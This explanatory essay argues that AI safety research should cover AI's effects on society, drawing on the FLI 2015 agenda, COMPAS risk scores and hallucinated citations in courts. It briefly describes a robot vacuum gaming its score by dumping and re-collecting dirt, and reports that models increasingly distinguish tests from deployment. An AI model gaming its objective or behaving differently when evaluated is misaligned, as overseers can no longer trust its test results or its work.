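# Why AI safety research should keep AI's effect on society beneficial as systems grow more capable

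## The argument and where it comes from

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers disagree about whether the work ends once each system behaves as its makers specified. Some think it must also keep AI's effect on society beneficial as systems grow more capable, because people can end up worse off after a court, a benefits office or an army adopts a system, even if the system behaves exactly as specified.

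Alignment, a narrower term, means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or society intend, though these groups can want different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, defines misalignment as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and treats whose intentions count as dependent on context. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them, unlike a program that only plays chess. The best-known kind of general-purpose AI is the large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text and then generates text.

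Social effects are the changes, good or bad, that the use of AI causes in people, institutions and markets, beyond any single output. A chatbot's wrong answer about a tax rule is a faulty output. If the tax office closes its telephone line because most callers now ask a chatbot, that is a social effect, even if every answer is right.

### The letter, the agenda and the explanatory page

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a private conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. AI researchers from universities and companies met there with legal, economic and risk experts. They came away with research priorities on technical, legal and economic questions (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The institute published its open letter within days, and Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI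 Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories observed that AI research had so far worked mostly on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose, and they recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial". Over 8,000 people had signed by the time the institute last revised the text, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The wording suited people who feared superhuman AI as well as people like Oren Etzioni, who thought the press made far too much of that fear. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers thought such work worthwhile, but not that they agreed on anything more specific.

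*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, sets out the specific agenda behind the letter. Its first item is labour market forecasting, which covers which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. It then turns to disrupted markets, policies for adverse effects, and whether output per head would still measure welfare in a heavily automated economy. Law and ethics come next, including liability, autonomous weapons and privacy, and only then computer science.

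The legal part also shows that Russell and colleagues were concerned with benefits as much as harms. They remark that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, car makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The cars in that example work well, but whether the public gets the benefit depends on the law.

The phrase about keeping AI's impact on society beneficial comes from *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for general readers. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) cites the page under Ariel Conn's name, dated November 2015. The page's near-term case for AI safety research starts from that goal, which FLI says motivates work in economics and law as well as in technical fields. A fault in the software that runs a pacemaker, a trading system or a power grid is much more serious than a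 laptop crash.

### Five claims

None of these texts lays the argument out premise by premise. Together with later writing, they support a version with five claims:

- Institutions already use AI in law, economic administration and security.
- They will use it more widely as systems become more capable and versatile.
- A system that meets its tests can still harm society.
- Study of these effects has to start before the use of AI becomes hard to reverse.
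- Safety researchers should do part of that study.

The claim about AI's present use rests on observation. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, point to its use in healthcare, finance and policing, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life.

The claim about wider use is a forecast, and Russell and colleagues give a mechanism for it. Once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, so people invest more in research, which brings further improvements. This explains why capability should grow, but it explains less about adoption, because people and organisations do not necessarily start using a technology as fast as it improves.

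Most of the disagreement is about the other three claims. If meeting the tests were enough to protect society, technical work on each system would suffice. If society could easily undo a bad deployment, it could wait to see the effects before acting. A reader can also accept all but the last claim and still think that economists, lawyers and sociologists should be the ones to study AI's effect on society.

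### Why meeting the specification is not enough

Russell and colleagues divide the technical work on robustness into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that a system which meets its specification doesn't have unwanted effects. Security means protecting the system from deliberate interference by outsiders, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it once it is running. The argument about AI's effect on society develops from the concern with validity.

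Start with the best case, in which engineers have a mathematical proof about their system. Such a proof has the form:

*If the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ.*

Here φ is the environmental assumption, what the designers take to be true of the world in which the system will run, and ψ is the specification, the stated requirement that they build and test the system to meet. The proof implies a good outcome only under two further conditions, which it does not establish: φ must hold in the real world, and behaviour that satisfies ψ must be behaviour that people want.

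Engineers might prove that a car stays in its lane provided that φ holds, where φ is the assumption that its cameras can see the lane markings. If snow covers the markings, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply, so the car may leave its lane.

To illustrate a wrong requirement ψ, Russell and colleagues use an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. A designer gives a robot vacuum cleaner the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. Its best strategy is then to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. If the floor starts with ten grams of dirt, cleaning it once scores ten. Dumping and re-collecting the dirt nine times raises the score to a hundred, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass. This can happen even if every assumption about the room is true and the software has no bugs. The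 mistake is in the requirement, which should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

In a mixed case, the system satisfies ψ and the result is bad only because φ is false. For example, the robot might have the better requirement, a clean floor (ψ), while its designers assume that anything small on a floor is dirt (φ). If someone drops an earring, the robot will clean the floor as required but put the earring in the container with the dirt.

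Russell and colleagues think one cannot prove, at least not straightforwardly, that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. They add that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, as software engineers commonly find. The difficulty grows with the range of tasks. One can imagine writing down what a vacuum cleaner should do, but they say that even a literal translation of a body of law into formal terms would be unsatisfactory, because legislators assume that people with ordinary background values will interpret the text case by case.

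Current general-purpose systems do not meet the best case, because their developers have test results rather than the proof that the account above assumes. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes a good test result even weaker evidence.

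The argument so far concerns a single machine. It extends to society because using a system can make φ false. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, illustrates this with a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. When software sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there because more of them are present, and the new records lead the software to send still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even when officers record crime accurately. If designers assume that crime records are independent of the software's output, deploying the software makes that assumption false. Großmann also argues that widely used AI systems may change the preferences and values by which people later judge them, so a requirement ψ that was right at launch may not stay right.

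One objection is that if alignment means doing what society intends, and society does not intend to be harmed, then an aligned system cannot, by definition, harm society. Großmann reasonably answers that judging misalignment by the eventual outcome lets people apply the word to any failure and makes it impossible to test. He imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have had every reason to call it aligned, but if transformers later did severe damage, the outcome-based definition would make the system misaligned after the fact. He therefore wants developers to fix the target in advance, as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. Evidence could then support or undermine the claim that an aligned system can harm society.

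### Sound systems that do harm together

Later writers stress that systems that each work properly can still do harm in combination, a risk the 2015 agenda barely touches. Russell and colleagues expected that engineers might prove properties of separate components and then, knowing how the components connect, derive a guarantee for the whole. That is plausible inside one machine with one design team, but when a thousand firms each deploy their own system, nobody specifies how the systems connect.

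Even if every system meets its own requirement (ψ₁ to ψₙ in the notation above), society may not meet the requirement one would want of it, because none of the individual requirements covers the systems' combined effect. Großmann summarizes this by saying that alignment does not compose. His paper gives the example of public consultations. Anyone could always send hundreds of comments to a public body, but doing so took time and money, and the procedures implicitly relied on that. An AI system that helps one citizen write one comment is doing nothing wrong. But when such help becomes easy to get and widely used, an office staffed to handle a few hundred comments may receive more than it can process.

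Whittlestone and Clarke attribute an older case, the "flash crash" of 2010, to automated trading algorithms without sufficient oversight. The US stock market fell by a trillion dollars in a crash that lasted about 36 minutes, which illustrates how quickly linked systems can go wrong. They do not say whether each algorithm met its own specification, so the crash is an imperfect example.

The experiments are only suggestive. Großmann reports that Shen and colleagues compared single models with organisations of several models, all trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations reached business goals more effectively but scored worse on the ethical criteria. In a study of opinion dynamics by De Marzo and colleagues, agents that each had a default position drifted as a group towards the opposite one because they tended to conform. Großmann concedes that none of the studies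 he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies are evidence against the hope that good individual behaviour automatically produces good group behaviour, but they don't establish how often it fails to.

Much of the remaining literature is conceptual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates systemic risks from misuse and misalignment because systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, argue that one cannot treat alignment as a property of each agent when many agents interact. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the causes as mutual influence, incentives and the shape of the network that connects the components. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, defines multi-agent risks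 more concretely, saying that incentives can lead to conflict or collusion and that the structure of the system can let one failure set off others.

People who regard AI as a "normal technology", as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do, would reply that institutions shape the effects of any technology. The office could cap the number of comments, and an exchange can halt trading. Großmann agrees but adds that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, sometimes in ways that create new risks. General argument will not settle which of these happens, because it depends on the particular institution.

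### Studying the effects in time

The standard argument against waiting until harm is visible comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, who described a dilemma of control in a 1980 book. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, firms have invested in the technology, staff have built routines around it, and some people's income depends on it.

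*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on forty years of environmental and safety policy, shows that good control is possible, contrary to a literal reading of the dilemma, which would rule it out at any time. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, because combustion and its pollutants were well understood even when the engines were new. Civil aviation became extraordinarily safe because its operators built precaution into equipment, procedures and training. The article also finds that control has gone badly for newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and technologies that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits the last two descriptions rather well, which is a reason to take the dilemma more seriously for AI than for car exhausts.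 Even the success with cars depended on the environment being resilient enough for late action to work. For AI, one would have to ask whether labour markets, or trust in courts, are resilient enough too.

Collingridge advised keeping several options open, preferring choices that can be corrected later, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling draw attention back to this advice, which goes beyond simply telling governments to regulate early. They think people cite Collingridge far more often than they engage with him. An agency that follows his advice might run a new system beside the old procedure for a year and keep the staff who know how the old procedure works.

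Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for general-purpose AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed and acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The claim about timing is therefore about research, because a mistaken early rule can do much more harm than spending a research budget. Early research also has limits. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that even present effects are hard to assess, since they are spread unevenly across society and hard to separate from the effects of other technologies.

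The 2015 agenda has its own argument for acting under uncertainty, an analogy with insurance. A homeowner pays for fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down; it is enough that the chance is not negligible. Russell and colleagues argue that a modest investment in research needs no more than that. One can write the reasoning out. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that research would avert, and *c* the cost of the research. On a simple expected-value reckoning, the research is worth its cost when

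*p × r × L > c.*

If *p* is one in a hundred and *r* is one in ten, that holds whenever the loss would be more than a thousand times the cost of the research.

This argument refutes the common reply that nobody needs to study the harm because it is unlikely. It does not prove that *r* is above zero, because research can find nothing, whereas an insurer owes the payout by contract. It also does not justify spending more than the "modest" sum its proponents ask for, or establish whether the money should go to computer scientists or labour economists.

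Russell and colleagues also make the argument about a particular risk, AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and they offer little support for a non-negligible *p*. They cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and an Astronomer Royal who dismissed space travel. FLI's explanatory page includes the Rutherford story but also mentions the fusion plants and flying cars that never came. The analogy is hardly needed for social effects that people can already observe, where the open questions are how large the effects are and what would change them.

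### Whose job it is

Russell and colleagues end by stating that it "is the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial," but they offer little argument for this there. AI will have more impact, but that alone does not show who should be responsible for it, and they call for economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as AI researchers.

Their discussion of validity contains a better argument. They say that deciding what counts as good behaviour in a field requires knowing which engineering techniques exist, how reliable they are and what trade-offs they allow. A judge can say what a fair procedure is, but probably can't predict how a given model will handle a kind of case that was missing from its training data. People who build and test systems are best placed to state φ and ψ openly, so that others can check them against the world, but they have no such advantage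 in forecasting wages.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2017 paper by Seth Baum, also distinguishes the technical challenge of designing beneficial systems from the social challenge of getting people to use those designs. Baum found so little earlier research on the social challenge that he took his examples from fields such as environmental protection. This supports only the modest claim that safety researchers should do part of the work, not that they could do it alone.

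### From more research to a moratorium

FLI's position has changed a lot since 2015. Its explanatory page describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. FLI argued there that the best way to win was to help wisdom grow faster by supporting safety research, rather than to impede the technology.

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on experiments with the most capable systems and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts across general tasks. The institute wants the moratorium to last until developers can offer safety guarantees in proportion to the risks and the world has had a meaningful say. It considers current AI development unsafe and unaccountable, and believes only regulation can provide the necessary oversight. Its demands have grown since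 March 2023, when it published a letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

FLI still funds technical safety research and still expects great benefits from AI, most of which, it argues, do not require superintelligence. If anything, it puts more emphasis on social effects than before. It now opposes extreme concentration of power, whether in governments, companies or AI systems, and counts political chaos and the collapse of shared knowledge among the extreme risks.

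The people who signed the 2015 letter endorsed research, and many of them would not have signed the later call for a moratorium. Someone can also accept all five claims and reject the moratorium, since the claims concern what researchers should study and when. But the organisation has given up a hope it promoted in 2015, that more research would be enough for wisdom to keep up with the technology. This casts doubt on that hope, because although it is an advocacy group's judgement rather than a measurement, the group had good reason to want the original plan to work.

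## Risk scores and language models in the courts

Courts in the United States were using software to predict defendants' behavior long before lawyers could use chatbots to draft briefs. The best-known program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS is far simpler than a language model, but it provides unusually good evidence on whether a system can pass its tests and still harm society, because journalists obtained thousands of its scores and compared them with what people later did.

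### What COMPAS takes in and how judges use it

COMPAS, a program developed by Northpointe (now equivant), uses criminal records and a questionnaire. It became famous through *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica. *Machine Bias* describes 137 questions, none about race, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. Some ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take drugs illegally, and how often the defendant got into fights at school.

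Most of the answers go into a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and do not affect the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a critical article. The risk score depends largely on criminal history, and Northpointe treats the exact weights as a trade secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 means that people with similar records have often reoffended. Insurers reason similarly when they charge young drivers more without knowing which of them will crash.

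Corrections departments first used such tools to plan supervision and treatment. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts. Judges received the scores anyway, because Wisconsin attached them to the background report judges read before sentencing. The designers' assumption about the environment (φ in the previous section) was no longer true.

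In 2013 the Wisconsin judge James Babler sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and the defence had agreed to a plea deal. COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, and Babler rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After hearing Brennan's testimony on appeal, he cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. By his estimate, the score had added six months. Such direct estimates are rare because judges seldom say what sentence they would have given without a score.

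### The ruling in *State v. Loomis*

The leading decision on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales, which cover misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The trial judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision. Yet according to the background report that contained them, the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

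Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process. Because the formula was secret, he could not verify that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score also described a group rather than him individually, and it took his gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue that the score was wrong. Such a check can catch errors in the inputs, but it does little for a defendant who accepts every answer and doubts the weight the formula gives them. On the second argument, the court accepted that basing a sentence on the score alone might violate the right to an individual sentence. It did not think this had happened, because the trial judge had relied on other factors and said he would have passed the same sentence without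 COMPAS.

The ruling does restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not rely on them to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to imprison someone, and they may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing them must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights secret
- nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population
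- some studies ask whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- staff must keep monitoring and readjusting it as populations change.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but don't indicate how much to doubt it, so the judge still can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it. The court's position is also hard to maintain. If the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, the score contributed nothing, and if the score changed the sentence, it is hard to say how it differs from a determining factor.

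The missing Wisconsin study is relevant to the claim that research should start before the use of AI becomes hard to reverse. The state introduced COMPAS throughout its corrections system in 2012, and one official described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" with scores available at every decision point. ProPublica reports that New York began a pilot in 2001 and extended the tool to almost every probation department by 2010, but did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not cover race.

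### Two measures of fairness

ProPublica did look at race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that it used a public records request to obtain the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Judges there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a flag. The results for black and white defendants were as follows.

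| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend. This false positive rate was almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS failed to flag, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

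Northpointe rejected that conclusion. *Response to ProPublica*, equivant's summary of Northpointe's reply, says the same data demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group. Among those COMPAS flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could draw roughly the same inference from a flag whatever the defendant's race.

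Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward data and found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity for any reasonable cut-off and that the gap in error rates was real. The gap remained when she raised the cut-off for flagging a defendant, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low.

### Why both sides could be right

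Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together in any group:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

- *p* is the prevalence, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV* is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- *FNR* is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- *FPR* is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags.

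In the formula, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, and 1 − *FNR* is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. Their product is the number of correct flags per non-reoffender. The middle fraction is the number of false flags per correct flag, so multiplying by it gives the number of false flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (*PPV* = 0.6), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (*FNR* = 0.4). The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

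In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

In group B, 300 people reoffend and 700 do not. The tool flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not, so the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%.

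Someone in group A who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone in group B who does not, although the tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the predictive value at 60% would make the tool miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, it cannot have the same predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both.

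In Chouldechova's Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once predictive values were equal. According to the formula and ProPublica's counts, the difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. A county could change those shares by using a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

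The reoffending rates are open to question because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the figure of 51% is too high relative to the figure for white defendants, and some flags that look correct in the table reflect policing as much as behaviour. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. But accuracy is measured against the same arrest records, so it can't be used to check how reliable those records are.

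### A choice that no accuracy test settles

Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016), writing in the *Washington Post*, saw the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as an ethical question about what makes an algorithm fair. One argument for equal predictive value is that a score of 8 should justify the same inference about any defendant, so that judges do not have to adjust it for race. An argument for equal error rates is that a defendant who will not reoffend should not face a greater risk of wrongful detention because others in the same group reoffend more often.

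Both positions are reasonable, and both sides can calculate their preferred measure from the same table. A more careful test of the tool would give more precise numbers but would not show which of them ought to be equal. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Better prediction would still help. If the tool in the example had a predictive value of 90% and missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to 10% in group A and about 4% in group B. Group A's rate would still be more than twice as high, but the difference would harm far fewer people. Greater accuracy therefore lowers the stakes of choosing between the standards, but does not remove the need to choose.

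The harm done by a false positive also depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which people who are flagged get a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds a year in the example above, members of group A who would not have reoffended serve on average about 2.7 months more than their counterparts in group B. If a flag instead leads to a place in a good treatment programme, a false positive may do little harm or even some good. A judge in Napa County, California, told ProPublica that the scores helped him choose probation conditions but did not show whether someone should go to prison.

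COMPAS met a sensible test of fairness but wrongly flagged black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. This is strong evidence that meeting a test does not protect society. The case also supports a limited role for technical researchers. Chouldechova's formula rules out promising every fairness standard at once, but it can't determine which one a legislature should adopt. Amsterdam later used a welfare system to test the separate question of whether an agency can reduce such bias by adjusting a model.

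### The case for risk scores

A judge without a risk score still has to predict what the defendant will do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Intuitive predictions are also sometimes wrong, but nobody publishes their error rates by race. Reviews of the research have generally found that statistical tools predict reoffending better than professional judgement alone.

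Supporters also hope that scores will keep low-risk people out of prison. Virginia began using a risk tool to sentence nonviolent offenders in 2002, and by 2014 judges were giving nearly half of those assessed with it alternatives to prison. ProPublica reports that growth in the state's prison population slowed to 5% after 2005, from 31% in the previous decade. Other things also changed in those years, so the tool may explain only part of the slowdown.

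The best-known estimate of the potential benefit comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Kleinberg had also helped prove a result much like Chouldechova's about the conflict between fairness measures. The team trained a model on a large set of bail decisions in New York City. They could not simply compare the model's choices with the judges', because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

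The researchers avoided part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Some judges release many more people than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe. They used the model to select more people to jail from this group, until the total number jailed matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

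In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, but the researchers also found reductions in violent crime. They concluded that the city could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

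If even half of that were achievable, refusing to use such tools would also harm people, including many defendants whom judges now jail unnecessarily. However, the figures are upper estimates from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides who goes to jail. Real judges can overrule a score or give it more weight than its designers intended, as Babler did. The city would also still have to choose between less crime and less jailing, which is a social choice like the one between fairness measures.

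### Invented citations

Public authorities chose to buy COMPAS for the courts, which gave someone an opportunity to ask for a validation study. General-purpose AI can reach the courts without such a decision, because a lawyer, or someone without a lawyer, can ask a chatbot for a legal argument. The answer will resemble real legal writing, but it may cite a case that never existed, with plausible names, a court and a year. Researchers call such invented content a hallucination.

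In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, an early and much-publicised case of this kind. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. At the end of 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

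Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in mid-October; 885 of them concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of these lawyers had used tools made for legal research. Such tools usually look up real documents before writing an answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which the tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

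Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis by the company LawDistrict that sorted 3,609 errors by type. Just over half were citations of cases that do not exist. Another 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% attributed to a judge words that do not appear in the opinion. Misdescriptions are probably the hardest to catch, because a clerk who looks up the case will find it and has to read it to see the problem.

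These cases support the claims that people already use AI in law and that its use spreads as systems become more versatile. They are weaker evidence that a system can do harm even when it passes its tests, since a fictitious case is a faulty output. The social effect is extra work for others. An opponent or a clerk may have to search for a case that took the filer seconds to generate, and judges complain that the problem distracts them from the merits.

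### What the count cannot show

Nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI, so nobody can turn the database's count of 2,334 into a rate. If there were 100,000 such filings, about 2.3% would have led to a recorded problem, which would be alarming. If there were ten million, the rate would be about 0.02%, which might compare well with the mistakes that lawyers make without AI.

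The numerator is uncertain too. Charlotin includes a decision when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and he adds some in which AI use was only alleged. He does not try to track every false citation, and errors that no one noticed can't appear. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate British tracker that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Charlotin's total also includes cases that ended without a professional sanction. Vaquill found such a sanction in only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and many other entries record just a warning.

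Trends are also hard to interpret. Legal Reader describes an accelerating problem, with 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 against 526 in all of 2025. Robert reports a decline during 2026, from 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Both can be true, because case numbers began 2026 much higher than in 2025 and then fell. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the fall, but lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every false citation. The counts for the latest quarters could still rise as he finds more decisions.

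Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". If the decline continues, it will be evidence against the fear that such harms are always hard to reverse, since courts will have contained this one within a few years using existing powers and better tools. The database also records only failures, so it would omit a tenant who could not afford a lawyer and used a chatbot to write a sound reply to an eviction claim.

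### Judges' own orders and the rules on AI

Errors of this kind have also appeared in judges' orders. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both judges attributed the errors to staff who had used AI tools and to drafts issued before the usual review.

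Judge Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists the faults in his order, including a nonexistent appeal decision, invented passages of the Mississippi law and statements from fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its core legal reasoning. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed. In October 2026 it set aside a later injunction in the case and sent the case to another judge, saying that an observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings.

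A false citation in an order does more harm than one in a brief, because an order binds people until a court overturns it. Charlotin attributes hallucinated material to both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. The State*, a murder case. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

The rules in force in late 2026 mostly extend duties that lawyers already had. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. One southern state went further in 2026 and amended its court rules to make filers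 verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Courts have also used penalties to encourage prompt admissions. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. It also required their firm to make certifications for two years.

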